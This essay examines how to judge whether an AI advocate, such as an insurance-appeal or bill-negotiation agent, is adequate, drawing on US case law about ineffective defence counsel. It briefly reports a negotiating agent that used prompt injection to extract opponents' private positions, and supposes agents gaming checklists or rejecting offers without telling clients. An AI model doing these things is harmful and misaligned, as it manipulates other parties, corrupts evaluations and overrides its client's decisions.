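# Measuring whether an AI advocate is adequate when outcomes are hard to observe

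## Why an advocate's results say little about the advocate's work

An advocate acts for one party against an opposing party. It can be a person, such as a defence lawyer or union negotiator, or an AI agent, such as a program that writes to an insurer on a patient's behalf. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages or making phone calls, with little supervision. An advocate is adequate when its work meets a stated minimum standard. Adequacy is hard to measure because advocacy is a low-feedback task, meaning that the result comes late, is noisy, or does not show what better work would have achieved. Researchers and courts have struggled for decades to measure the adequacy of criminal defence lawyers, and the same difficulty now arises with AI agents.

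### AI agents that act for one side

Some of these agents handle household bills. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, whose Meta Muse agent phoned companies for him. It cancelled one subscription and negotiated another down, saving him about $500 a year. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, describes American agents that search bank statements for forgotten subscriptions and haggle with customer service. Loupia adds that in France, an agent may sometimes be haggling with another AI.

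Some AI advocates help patients appeal when health insurers refuse coverage. A third of insured American adults say an insurer has refused them a service or a drug in the past two years, according to a poll cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The startup Claimable charges about $50 to appeal a refusal. Its language model writes the appeal letter using a curated collection of medical studies, insurance law and earlier appeals. The company sends the letter to the insurer and sometimes also to executives, politicians and journalists, as the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

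The English law firm Garfield AI uses an AI litigation assistant to pursue unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It won its first trial in 2026. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a freelance consultant recovered £7,000 in fees from a client, and that the judge dismissed the client's counterclaim. The AI had produced the claim, the reply to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that the consultant paid about £400 in AI fees, and that her opponent had both solicitors and a barrister.

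So Lindsey saved money and the consultant won. Were their advocates any good?

### Four reasons why results are weak evidence

In one invented case, Ana's insurer refuses to pay for a drug because a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis code. Her advocate sends a short letter that quotes the wrong clause of the policy and leaves out her doctor's note. A reviewer at the insurer notices the clerk's mistake without help from the letter and pays the next day. In another invented case, Ben's policy excludes the treatment he wants. His advocate finds the one exception that might fit him, obtains a specialist's letter, cites the relevant trials and files on time. The insurer passes the case to its medical director, who writes a careful rebuttal, and seven months later Ben receives a private letter of refusal.

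Suppose Ana had a 90% chance of winning with the sloppy letter and would have had 98% with a good one, while Ben had a 20% chance with good work and would have had 5% with sloppy work. Ben's advocate raised his chances by 15 percentage points, and Ana's lowered hers by 8. But Ana won and Ben lost, so anyone who counts wins will rank Ana's advocate higher.

The difference between Ana's and Ben's results came mostly from the strength of their cases. With equally good advocates, they would still have been 78 points apart, far more than either advocate could add or lose. Real success rates also depend on the strength of the cases. *Warris Bokhari* (Mosbergen, 2026), a profile of Claimable's co-founder, gives his estimate that 80% of the company's appeals succeed; two months later PYMNTS gave the company's figure as about three in four. Patients in general lose more than half of their appeals,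 according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. A gap this large could arise even if the AI's letters were no better than anyone else's. Suppose a quarter of all appeals concern plain mistakes, which insurers reverse 90% of the time whoever writes the letter, and the rest concern judgement calls, which they reverse 30% of the time. Patients then win 45% of appeals overall, while a service whose customers bring three plain mistakes for every judgement call wins 75%.

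Sorting, the tendency of certain cases to go to certain advocates, distorts simple comparisons of results. Nobody has published figures showing how much it affects Claimable, but some effect seems likely, since the company covers only 28 conditions and its customers are people who thought the fight worth $50. Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) profiled a 30-year-old AI-assisted patient who had controlled his Crohn's disease with the same drug since he was 12. His insurer gave way the same day, but 18 years of successful treatment would be a strong argument whoever made it.

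An advocate's result also depends on its opponent. Ana's reviewer was helpful and Ben's was formidable, and neither advocate chose them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) summarises an MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Opposing agents routinely walked away from one that its designer had told to care only about winning. Another scored well by using prompt injection (planting text that the opposing model treats as an instruction) to get opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions. Its score partly reflects how vulnerable those opponents were, and would presumably drop against better-defended ones. Repeated dealings also make results harder to interpret. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the AI negotiator at the shipping company Maersk obtained better prices after more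 rounds with the same supplier. Revilla and Saenz attribute this to the AI growing smarter, which may be right, but the supplier was also learning what Maersk would accept, and a human expert approved the final agreement.

Results can also be delayed and private. Ben waited seven months, and only he saw the answer. Most Garfield disputes settle before trial, so the terms usually stay between the parties. The firm reports more than 600 claims started and more than £500,000 "recovered or resolved", or roughly £830 per claim. Without knowing how much clients were owed, nobody can tell whether that is most of the money or a small part of it. Even the trial result is hard to interpret. The court's judgment is unreported, the dispute turned on the terms of an oral agreement, and a human barrister conducted the advocacy in court, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered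 law firm*. The win may have come from good papers, a good cross-examination or a client who was telling the truth.

Finally, nobody sees the result that a better advocate would have won. Lindsey knows that he saves $500 a year, but not whether a tougher agent would have saved him $800. In one case he did see what a further attempt could add. On Muse's suggestion, he asked a shop to match a lower price on shirts he had already bought, and the shop refused. Most people would have stopped there, but Muse suggested that he ask for a one-time courtesy exception, and he received $54.11. Usually nobody tries again, and the refusal seems to result from the case itself rather than the advocate's work. Clients are poor judges of the difference. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people with weaker AI agents got worse deals and did not notice. Advocates may not be much better, since most lawyers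 believe they are above average, according to surveys cited in Anderson and Heaton's *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012).

Advocates can change outcomes. Anderson and Heaton studied Philadelphia murder cases, in which the court assigned lawyers by rotation, and found that the type of lawyer made a very large difference. But a single result is weak evidence of whether an advocate is adequate. Suppose an adequate advocate wins 60% of a given type of case and an inadequate one wins 50%. An evaluator who is initially 50% confident that an advocate is adequate should be only about 55% confident after seeing one win.

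### What programmers and mathematicians have instead

A programmer can run tests and learn within minutes whether the code gives the right outputs. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program that verifies each step against fixed rules of logic. Tests miss bugs, and a proof checker cannot determine whether the theorem was worth proving or whether its formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. But the results come quickly, the tests do not adapt to make the programmer fail, and a hundred programmers can attempt the identical problem.

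Advocacy has no equivalent check for the whole job, but parts of it can be checked. For example, anyone with a law library can catch a false citation on the day it is filed, regardless of who later wins. Slaughter and May describe a 2026 ruling, *Munir*, in which an English immigration tribunal dealt with two cases where lawyers had put incorrect citations before it.

That is a process measure, which records what the advocate did, such as facts investigated, advice given or deadlines met. An outcome measure records what the client got, such as a verdict, a sentence, a price or an award. Process measures avoid much of the noise in results, and they would have put Ben's advocate ahead of Ana's. But they may measure something that doesn't help clients, such as whether an agent opened every document in a file, which it can do without understanding any of them.

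Evaluators also need to distinguish "adequate" from "better". A comparison between two advocates shows which is better, but both may still miss filing deadlines, or both may be excellent. A client deciding whether to rely on an AI advocate at all needs to know whether it meets a minimum standard, and a ranking cannot show that until someone has defined the standard.

### Criminal defence in the United States

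The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people accused of crimes a right to a lawyer, and in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) the Supreme Court required states to provide one for felony defendants who cannot pay. About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia cannot pay, according to Anderson and Heaton. Public defenders and appointed private counsel do most of this work. Public defenders work for organisations that defend people who cannot pay, while appointed private counsel are lawyers in private practice whom a court assigns and pays. Around 2000, 80% of the hundred largest counties used both in felony cases. Counties and cities covered 68.8% of the cost of indigent defence in those counties, and states covered 25.3%. In Philadelphia's murder cases, judges took turns choosing the private lawyers and the county paid them, so the lawyers did not face even the weak pressure of clients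 taking their business elsewhere.

Few of these cases reach a jury. Well over nine in ten convictions come from guilty pleas, mostly after plea bargaining, in which the prosecutor offers a lesser charge or a lighter sentence and the defendant gives up the right to a trial. Prosecutors and courts don't have time to try every case. Defendants face a much longer sentence if they lose at trial, and those in jail awaiting trial can sometimes go home sooner by pleading guilty. Defence lawyers therefore mostly negotiate, much like the agents that bargain over bills. The bargaining happens in private, and a plea leaves no trial record to show how strong the prosecution's evidence was.

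A convicted defendant can challenge the conviction in stages. The first is an appeal, in which a higher court looks for legal errors in the case record. An appeal rarely exposes poor preparation, because a witness the lawyer never interviewed does not appear in the record. A defendant who pleaded guilty has usually given up most grounds of appeal. The next stage is post-conviction review, a separate proceeding, usually in state court, where the defendant can present new evidence, including evidence of what the lawyer failed to do. Most complaints about defence lawyers belong here. To succeed, a defendant must show both that the lawyer's work was unreasonable and that there is a reasonable probability it changed the result. The constitutional right to a free lawyer generally ends after the first appeal, so many prisoners argue these claims without one.

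A state prisoner who loses in state court can petition a federal court for habeas corpus, an order used to test whether imprisonment is lawful. The prisoner must normally have taken the claim through the state courts first. Since 1996, federal law has set a one-year time limit and sharply restricted when a federal judge may overturn a state court's decision. Federal prisoners file a similar motion in the court that sentenced them. Years may pass before a court examines the lawyer's work.

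### Human and AI advocates as objects of measurement

Criminal defence is a useful comparison because it presents all four difficulties, its high stakes have led people to study it closely, and some courts have assigned lawyers more or less at random. But a criminal court has a judge, rules that bind the prosecutor and a route for review, and an AI advocate's setting may lack these, as a phone call about a subscription does. Bargaining can also leave both parties better off, which a criminal sentence seldom does, and a company that forces a supplier's price down this year may be worse off for it the next, so price alone is a poor measure of how well a negotiation went.

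A human lawyer's file holds only what the lawyer wrote down and kept, so years later it can be impossible to tell whether the lawyer considered a witness and rejected her or never looked. An AI advocate can log every document it opens, every search it runs and every message it sends. These logs provide much more material for file review, in which an experienced practitioner grades the case records. However, they are better evidence of what the advocate did than of why, because the reasoning a model writes out may not match the computation behind its choice.

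Thousands of clients may also use copies of the same AI advocate in the same week, so evidence about it accumulates far faster than it could for any lawyer. But a model that misreads a policy clause is likely to misread it for every client with that policy. And once the developer installs a new version, the old record describes a different advocate.

The largest difference from evaluating a human lawyer is that an evaluator can run the same case again with another AI advocate or a different computing budget (the model computation, tool use and time allowed for the case). A court can't retry a murder case with a new lawyer and participants who remember nothing of the first trial. An evaluator can use the replay to estimate what a better advocate might have won. But the replay needs an opponent, and if a simulated insurer replaces the real one, the replay is informative only to the extent that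 the simulation responds as the real insurer would have.

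## The legal standard for adequate defence and the reasons for its deference

The obvious candidate for a minimum standard is the test that American courts have applied to most complaints about defence lawyers since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). The test is low and vague, and it favours the lawyer. The justices explained at length why they wanted it that way, but only some of their reasons apply to AI advocates.

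### One lawyer's work on one sentencing

Over ten days in September 1976, a Florida man named Washington committed a series of crimes, including three murders. A court appointed an experienced criminal lawyer to defend him, but Washington mostly ignored the lawyer's advice, confessing to two of the murders, pleading guilty to everything, and giving up his right to have a jury advise the judge on his sentence. The lawyer came to think the case was hopeless.

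To prepare for the sentencing hearing, the lawyer talked to Washington and telephoned his wife and mother. He tried only once to meet the two women, without success. He looked for no other character witnesses and did not ask for a psychiatric examination. His plan was to rely on what Washington had told the judge while pleading guilty, which was that he accepted responsibility and had been under extreme stress because he couldn't support his family. The judge had a reputation for valuing defendants who owned up, and if the defence offered nothing more on these points, the prosecution could not cross-examine Washington about them or bring in its own psychiatrist. The lawyer also persuaded the judge to exclude Washington's criminal record. The judge sentenced Washington to death for all three murders.

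Washington then argued that his lawyer had failed him. He produced statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified, and reports by two experts who called him "chronically frustrated and depressed" over money. At the time, lower courts disagreed about how to judge such complaints. Some upheld a conviction unless the lawyer had turned the trial into a farce, while others ordered a new trial whenever the lawyer was incompetent, whatever the effect.

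### The performance test

The Supreme Court requires a defendant to pass two tests. For the performance test, he must show that his lawyer's work was unreasonable under "prevailing professional norms". The justices refused to be more specific. They listed a few basic duties, such as loyalty, consulting the client on important decisions and keeping him informed, but said these were not a checklist. They treated the American Bar Association's written standards for defence lawyers only as guides.

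The defendant has to identify particular acts or omissions, and the court judges them by what the lawyer knew at the time. The court starts from a strong presumption that the work was reasonable. If the lawyer's choice "might be considered sound trial strategy", the complaint fails. This review is deferential because the defendant carries the burden of proof and the court decides doubtful cases in the lawyer's favour.

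Courts defer more to a lawyer's strategic choice when the lawyer has investigated more before making it. Choices made after thorough investigation are "virtually unchallengeable". If the lawyer investigated less, the choice is only as reasonable as the decision to stop investigating. Suppose a client names an alibi witness. A lawyer who interviews her, finds her untrustworthy and decides not to call her to testify is almost safe from criticism. But a lawyer who never contacts her needs a good reason, such as the client's admission that the alibi is false.

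Several prisoners who won under this test had lawyers who skipped an obvious step. In *Rompilla v. Beard* (2005), the defence lawyers did not read the file on an earlier conviction, although they knew the prosecution would use that conviction to seek a death sentence. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the lawyer relied on a firearms expert he knew to be inadequate, because he wrongly believed the state would pay no more than $1,000 for one. Hinton was later exonerated and released after thirty years in prison.

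An evaluator can reuse this structure, whatever they think of the rest of *Strickland*, by looking first at what the advocate found out and being slow to criticise a choice that rests on good investigation.

### The prejudice test

Under the prejudice test, the defendant must show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The Supreme Court defined this as "a probability sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". A conceivable effect on the result is not enough, because almost everything a lawyer does could have one. But the defendant does not have to show that a different result was more likely than not.

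The Court gave no number for how far the required probability falls below "more likely than not". In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), it described the gap as slight and said that it matters "only in the rarest case". A judge relying on the original definition might accept 25%, while one relying on the later description might require close to 50%.

The invented patients from the previous section show which failures a threshold like this would catch. Assume good work never loses a case that sloppy work would have won. Imagine 100 patients like Ben, whose chances were 20% with good work and 5% with sloppy work, all get sloppy work. Five win. Of the 95 who lose, 15 would have won with a good advocate, so the probability that sloppy work changed the result for each loser is 15/95, or about 16%. Now imagine 100 patients like Ana, whose chances were 98% with good work and 90% with sloppy work, also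 get sloppy work. Ten lose, and eight of those would have won with a good advocate, so the probability is 80%.

Sloppy work led to 15 fewer wins in Ben's group and only eight fewer in Ana's. Yet a loser in Ana's group would easily pass the prejudice test, and a loser in Ben's group might well fail it. In general, if good work wins with probability *g* and sloppy work with probability *s*, the probability that sloppy work caused a given loss is (*g* − *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is never more than *g*. So if good work would win only 20% of the time, no loser can show more than a 20% probability that sloppy work caused the loss, however bad the advocate was. The test mostly detects bad work in strong cases, so it can miss a very bad advocate who specialises in weak ones.

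Courts must also assume that the decision-maker follows the law conscientiously. They disregard evidence that a particular judge is unusually lenient, because a defendant has no right to what the justices called "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker". This assumption makes sense for deciding whether a conviction should stand, but it makes less sense for measuring what a client lost, because a particular reviewer decides a patient's appeal and that reviewer's habits can affect the result.

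Washington failed both tests. The justices thought his lawyer's strategy was reasonable and the new evidence would hardly have changed how he appeared to the sentencing judge. It might even have hurt him, because the court would probably then have admitted his criminal record.

They also told lower courts to decide a case on prejudice alone whenever that was easier, which they expected to happen often. "The object of an ineffectiveness claim is not to grade counsel's performance," they explained. Most claims do fail because the defendant cannot prove prejudice, according to *Dreaming of Effective Assistance*, a law review article on lawyers who slept through parts of a trial. A court that rejects a claim for lack of prejudice may never decide whether the lawyer's work was adequate, so the rejection does not show that it was.

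### When courts presume harm

In *United States v. Cronic* (1984), decided the same day as *Strickland*, the Supreme Court described circumstances in which a defendant doesn't have to prove that he was worse off. Courts presume harm when the defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage, when the lawyer entirely failed to challenge the prosecution's case, or when even a fully competent lawyer would have been very unlikely to help. The Court's example of the last of these was *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), in which young, illiterate defendants went on trial for their lives with a lawyer who took responsibility for the case that day and had not prepared.

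Cronic did not qualify. The government had investigated him for four and a half years over a fraud involving more than $9.4 million in cheques. His lawyer withdrew shortly before the trial, and the judge appointed a young property lawyer who had never taken part in a jury trial and gave him 25 days to prepare. An appeals court thought these circumstances were enough to overturn the conviction. The Supreme Court disagreed and required Cronic to identify specific errors by his lawyer. It pointed out that every criminal lawyer has a first case and that experience with property deals might be useful in a financial trial.

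The justices also gave no weight to Cronic's own opinion of his lawyer. Cronic had praised the lawyer during the trial and attacked him afterwards. He said he had given the praise on a psychologist's advice, because the lawyer seemed to lack self-confidence.

These exceptions are narrow. In *Bell v. Cone* (2002), a prisoner complained that his lawyer had presented no mitigating evidence at his death-penalty hearing and had waived the closing argument. The Supreme Court applied the ordinary *Strickland* tests because the lawyer had failed only at particular points.

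If a lawyer "actively represented conflicting interests" and this made his work worse, the defendant also doesn't have to show that the conflict changed the result. That effect is hard to measure, because much of the damage lies in what the lawyer chose not to do. FindLaw's *Sixth Amendment Right to Effective Assistance of Counsel* explains that representing two defendants together does not automatically violate the right to effective counsel.

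Both exceptions are useful for evaluating AI advocates. If an agent lost access to its client's documents halfway through a case, or a software fault kept its appeal from reaching the insurer, an evaluator can fail it without estimating what a working agent would have won. The evaluator also needs to find out who pays the developer, because the log may not reveal a conflict of interest. For example, if the developer of an agent that negotiates phone bills takes commission from phone companies, the agent may be polite and competent on the call but never ask for the largest discount.

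### Bad advice about a plea bargain

*Strickland* is mainly about trials, but most defendants plead guilty. The Supreme Court extended the two tests to plea bargaining in stages, which it reviewed in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012). In *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985), a man had pleaded guilty after his lawyer misinformed him about parole. He lost because he had not claimed that he would otherwise have insisted on a trial. In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), the Court held that the right to effective counsel covers advice about whether a guilty plea would lead to deportation, which Padilla's lawyer had got wrong. In *Lee v. United States* (2017), it held that a defendant who gave up a trial because of bad advice need not also show that he would have done better at one.

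Frye's lawyer made a simpler mistake. Police had caught Frye driving with a revoked licence for the fourth time, and the prosecutor wrote to his lawyer with two offers. Under one, Frye would plead guilty to a lesser offence and the prosecutor would recommend 90 days in jail. The lawyer never told Frye about the offers, and they expired. Frye later pleaded guilty with no deal and got three years.

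In Missouri v. Frye, the US Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must generally tell their clients about formal plea offers. But Frye still had to show that he would have accepted an offer and that the prosecutor and the judge would have let it stand. It was doubtful that they would have, because police had arrested him again for the same offence two days after the offers expired.

In *Lafler v. Cooper*, decided on the same day, the client knew about the offers but turned them down, allegedly because his lawyer had convinced him that the prosecution could not prove intent. Prosecutors had twice offered a sentence of 51 to 85 months, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. A jury convicted him, and he received a minimum sentence more than three times as long. The state argued that a fair trial made up for any earlier bad advice, but the justices rejected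 this argument by five votes to four.

These cases suggest checking whether an AI negotiator let its client make the decisions that were his. If an agent turns down a £5,000 settlement without telling its client and later wins £6,000, the client is better off, but the agent risked his money without his permission.

### Deference on top of deference

A state prisoner who takes the same complaint to a federal court faces a second layer of deference. *Richter* shows how the two layers combine. Richter was serving life without parole for a murder in California. Evidence about the source of a pool of blood might have supported his account of the shooting, but his lawyer had consulted no blood experts. California's highest court rejected his complaint in one sentence, without giving reasons. A federal appeals court then decided that the lawyer's work had been inadequate and had harmed Richter.

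The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It explained that under a 1996 law, a federal judge must consider what arguments could have supported the state court's decision, including ones the state court never mentioned, rather than simply ask whether the lawyer's work was reasonable. The prisoner wins only if no fair-minded judge could accept any of those arguments. The justices called this review "doubly" deferential, since the federal judge defers both to the lawyer and to the state court that assessed the lawyer's work.

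Richter lost without a dissent, although Justice Ginsburg thought his lawyer's failure to consult blood experts fell below the constitutional minimum. She voted against Richter only because the rest of the prosecution's case was strong.

### Why the justices chose deference, and what Marshall answered

The majority in *Strickland* worried most about hindsight. Once a defence has failed, it is easy to conclude that some choice was unreasonable, and convicted defendants have an incentive to say so. The majority also thought there are "countless ways" to defend a client well, and that even the best lawyers would defend the same client differently. It thought detailed rules would limit lawyers' independence and could distract them from fighting for their clients.

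The Court also worried that close scrutiny might cause each failed defence to be followed by a second trial, this time of the lawyer. Lawyers could become timid, stop accepting assigned cases, and lose their clients' trust. In *Richter*, the Court added that the lawyer, unlike a reviewing court, was present at the proceedings, dealt with the client, the judge and the opposing side, and knew things that never entered the record.

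Justice Marshall dissented. He accepted that courts should avoid hindsight and give lawyers wide latitude over tactics, but he thought that telling lawyers to act reasonably "is to tell them almost nothing". He asked whether the majority meant a reasonable lawyer with enough pay and time or a reasonable appointed lawyer with too little of both, and whether the standard should vary between parts of the country. He also pointed out that much of a defence lawyer's job is not tactical, and he argued that courts could set uniform standards for preparing for trial, applying for bail, conferring with the client, objecting to significant errors and filing a notice of appeal.

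Marshall would have dropped the prejudice test. He argued that a good lawyer can sometimes discredit a case that looks unbeatable on paper, and that evidence of the harm may be missing from the record because the lawyer was incompetent. He also believed that even a clearly guilty defendant has a right to a competent defence, so a conviction after an incompetent one should not stand. He saw no need for the strong presumption, because the defendant already had the burden of proof and judges could dismiss weak complaints quickly.

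Marshall seems to have the stronger argument about routine tasks, because no sound strategy involves missing the deadline for an appeal that the client wants. His argument about prejudice is harder to assess. It combines a claim about evidence, that courts cannot reliably estimate the harm, with a claim about rights, that the harm shouldn't matter. Someone could accept the claim about evidence and still hesitate to order a new trial for every guilty person whose defence was incompetent.

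Some courts have taken positions in between. The appeals court in Washington's own case wanted the defendant to show a real and substantial disadvantage to his defence, after which the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it made no difference. Some states have used their own constitutions to relax the prejudice test. New York's courts ask whether the lawyer provided "meaningful representation", and they treat prejudice as important but not indispensable. In Alaska, a defendant need only raise a reasonable doubt about whether the lawyer's incompetence contributed to the conviction. In Hawaii, it is enough to show that the errors removed or substantially weakened a potentially good defence. Under a rule like Hawaii's, someone in Ben's position could complain that his advocate had overlooked the one exception that might fit him, and he would not have to prove that he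 would probably have won.

### Which reasons apply to an AI advocate

The *Strickland* majority was deciding when to undo a conviction. By the time of a retrial, witnesses forget, victims have to go through a second trial, and a guilty person may go free. Failing an AI advocate in an evaluation doesn't undo any past result, and the developer then has to improve it or clients use something else. An evaluator can therefore be much stricter than a court, and can measure harm separately instead of requiring it before calling the work inadequate.

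Hindsight remains a problem, because a reviewer who knows that Ben lost will look harder for mistakes in his appeal. An evaluator can deal with this by hiding the result from the reviewer, along with everything else the advocate did not know at the time. A court cannot, because a court reviewing a conviction always knows that the defendant lost. A presumption in the advocate's favour is a crude substitute for hiding the result, since it also protects advocates whose mistakes were obvious from the start.

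There can also be more than one sound strategy here. One good appeal for Ben might argue that the exception fits him, and another might argue that the policy is ambiguous. A grader who marks down every appeal that differs from his own approach is measuring agreement with himself. This is a reason to tolerate different strategies, but it doesn't excuse an advocate that never opened the specialist's letter.

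Knowledge outside the record matters less for an AI advocate that works through text, because its logs can preserve nearly everything it read. The courts' habit of imagining good reasons for a lawyer's choices is also harder to justify for such an advocate. In *Richter*, the justices did not require the lawyer to confirm that he had followed the strategy they attributed to him. An evaluator who can see in the logs that an agent never searched for medical studies does not need to imagine a tactical reason for leaving them out.

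The argument from independence is more complicated to apply to AI. Fear of criticism may make a lawyer timid. A model does not have that fear, but its developer does respond to reviews and may train the next version to score well on them. The majority's concern that detailed guidelines would distract lawyers from the client's cause therefore applies to AI at least as strongly. If a checklist rewards citing five studies, an agent may learn to cite five whether or not they help. Independence also requires that the other side not control the standard. An insurer that wrote the rules for appeals against its own refusals could forbid whatever methods worked best.

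The concern that harsh review will make lawyers less willing to serve mostly doesn't apply to software. Appointed lawyers can refuse poorly paid work, and a court that runs out of them has a serious problem. Software doesn't turn down clients because of a harsh review, but the company behind it can. Claimable already limits its service to certain conditions, and a company that expected a penalty for every lost appeal might stop accepting patients like Ben. This risk is a reason not to judge advocates by their losses, but a much weaker reason not to read their files.

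The majority's concern about trust still applies to AI advocates, but in a different form. A client may tell an AI advocate things that he would not want the insurer, his employer or a stranger to read. Evaluators who read the logs of real cases therefore need the client's consent or a reliable way to remove private details. Otherwise, clients will hold back facts that the advocate needs.

The strong presumption of competence has the least support when the advocate is an AI. The majority justified it on the ground that the legal profession maintains its own standards. Lawyers have degrees, pass exams and can lose their licences. Garfield AI is a law firm, so it has professional duties of its own, but nobody licenses a general-purpose agent to argue with a phone company. An AI advocate might be presumed competent if it passed tests on the kind of case it handles, and it would have to pass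 them again after a major update. Until then, the developer should have to show that the agent is adequate, rather than the client having to show that it is not.

### Choosing the norms

A court that judges a lawyer by "prevailing professional norms" can draw on bar association standards, the testimony of other lawyers and a long record of practice. AI advocates have no comparable profession, so an evaluator has to choose a reference point. If the norm were whatever most AI agents currently do, a mistake they all made would count as acceptable. There are three obvious candidates for the reference point.

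The most natural standard is that the agent must do at least as well as a minimally competent person in the same role. Clients can understand this, and for legal work the norms already exist. For other work, the evaluator has to decide which human to compare the agent with. No profession negotiates subscriptions, for example, so the realistic comparison may be with the client negotiating for himself.

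The larger problem is that some human norms reflect human limits. In *Richter*, the Court accepted that a lawyer has to "balance limited resources", and a lawyer with two days to prepare may reasonably skim a 3,000-page medical record. An AI agent may be able to read the whole record in minutes for a few dollars, but a minimum standard based on human lawyers would excuse it for not doing so.

Comparing the agent with the best available model solves that problem. If another model finds the decisive page at little extra cost, missing it is hard to excuse. But as a minimum standard, this comparison has odd results. An agent could become inadequate overnight because a competitor released a better model, although its own work had not changed. And if even the best model regularly missed filing deadlines, it would still pass. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for lawyers when it said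 the question is incompetence, not departure from "best practices".

A fixed checklist is easy to apply and treats every client alike. Marshall's routine tasks carry over well to an AI advocate: meet the deadline, read the refusal letter, obtain the records it mentions, cite only sources that exist, and tell the client about every offer. Even the Supreme Court laid down a fairly firm rule in *Frye*, where no good strategy would require breaking it. But nobody can list in advance every argument that a good advocate would notice, and a developer can train an agent that satisfies each item without understanding the case.

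A checklist, expert review and comparison with the best available model work better together than any of them does alone. The checklist should cover only steps that an advocate has no good reason to skip, and an agent that skips one should fail unless its file shows an unusual reason. Experienced practitioners should judge the rest against the minimum standard for human advocates, but should not accept shortage of time as an excuse for skipping work that takes an AI almost no effort. They can use the best available model to see what the agent missed and how easily it could have found it, but the agent should not fail merely for falling short of that model.

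Ana's advocate quoted the wrong clause and left out her doctor's note. She would have no claim under *Strickland* because she won, but her advocate still fails the combined standard.

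## How often deferential review detects inadequate defence

American court rulings under *Strickland* suggest that deferential review often passes inadequate defence work, although the exact rate is unknown. That rate matters to anyone who plans to evaluate AI advocates in a similar way.

### Validity and reliability

Garrett (2013), in *Validating the Right to Counsel*, applies the scientific concepts of validity and reliability to *Strickland*. A method is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Reliability alone is worth little, because two reviewers who pass every file will always agree without ever catching a bad advocate.

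Garrett mainly doubts the validity of the prejudice test, because a judge applying it has to guess what jurors would have done with evidence they never heard, or without evidence they did hear. Studies have found that mock jurors convict more often when they hear a confession, even one that police obtained through heavy pressure. Jurors may also put too much trust in confident eyewitnesses, and a judge's instruction to ignore a piece of evidence doesn't always remove its influence. But judges who review convictions rarely cite this research. There is much less research on what lawyers contribute, such as finding an alibi witness, or on how defendants decide whether to accept a plea bargain.

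Garrett also points out that the two *Strickland* tests measure different things. A lawyer who bores the jury, avoids eye contact and coughs throughout the trial may lose a winnable case, but courts treat this as personal style. Another lawyer may break a clear professional rule without affecting the result. Because a defendant has to pass both tests, review detects neither lawyer. Garrett accepts, though, that courts have good reasons not to regulate a lawyer's manner.

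### People whom DNA tests later cleared

Deferential review is best tested on cases where the defence is already known to have been inadequate. DNA exonerations come close, because they show that the jury convicted the wrong person. West (2010), in *Court Findings of Ineffective Assistance of Counsel Claims in Post‐Conviction Appeals*, searched the published appeals of the first 255 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. West was research director of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. Fifty-four of the 255 had complained about their lawyers and received a recorded ruling. Courts rejected 44 of these complaints and upheld seven. In the other three cases, they either found the lawyer's mistakes harmless or sent the case back to a lower court. West left out six more people because the courts had not addressed their complaints.

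Even seven is a generous count. Jimmy Bromgard won only a new lawyer, because his first one had failed to file an appeal. Anthony Hicks won after a DNA test had already pointed to his innocence. Willie Jackson won, but a higher court reinstated his conviction and he stayed in prison until DNA cleared him. That leaves four people, the same four that *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) counted among the first 200 exonerees. Three of them shared a lawyer who lost his licence over his conduct in another case. So before DNA evidence was available, the courts had made lasting findings against only two trial lawyers.

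Bromgard's lawyer hired no investigator or expert, made no opening statement, did not prepare him to testify and got his name wrong. According to Garrett, Bromgard's later complaints about his lawyer failed. The only fault a court acted on was the missing appeal, which anyone could have spotted from the court's own records.

The exonerations are also a check on how well judges assess the strength of the prosecution's evidence, which the prejudice test requires them to do. Garrett found written decisions for 133 of the first 200 exonerees. For comparison, he randomly chose convictions without DNA tests for the same crimes in the same states and periods. Courts had called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" for 10% of the exonerees and 8% of the comparison group. Excluding death sentences, they had reversed 9% of the exonerees' convictions and 10% of the others. Some people in the comparison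 group may also have been innocent, but if judges could reliably tell a strong case from a weak one, they should have called the evidence overwhelming less often for the exonerees than for the comparison group.

One of these misjudgements concerned Earl Washington, a Virginia prisoner unrelated to the *Strickland* case. His lawyer never showed the jury laboratory results suggesting that semen stains were not his. A court decided that the results would not have changed the verdict, given the other evidence, which was essentially a confession Washington made almost a year after the crime.

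### Two lawyers who never ordered a DNA test

Houston police arrested 16-year-old Josiah Sutton for a sexual assault in 1998. At his trial, the jury heard that his DNA exactly matched semen from the crime scene and that only one person in 694,000 could have left it. *Ineffective Assistance of Counsel in DNA Cases* (Scherr, 2022) reports that his lawyer consulted no expert and cross-examined only about laboratory procedures and sample handling. The lawyer had told Sutton's family that he needed money for an independent test, and West reports that they gave him $600 to $650. He kept the money and never ordered the test.

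When Sutton sought a new trial, the lawyer testified that the family had not paid enough and that no clean sample was left to test. Two relatives contradicted him about the money, and a laboratory technician contradicted him about the sample. A Texas appeals court ruled against Sutton in 2001. It found the lawyer's work acceptable and noted that Sutton had not produced an independent test result to show that testing would have helped. It suggested that the family complain to the state bar about the money. The next year, an audit found that the laboratory had misread the results. The crime-scene profile would have fitted about one in eight Black people, and Sutton's DNA did not match it.

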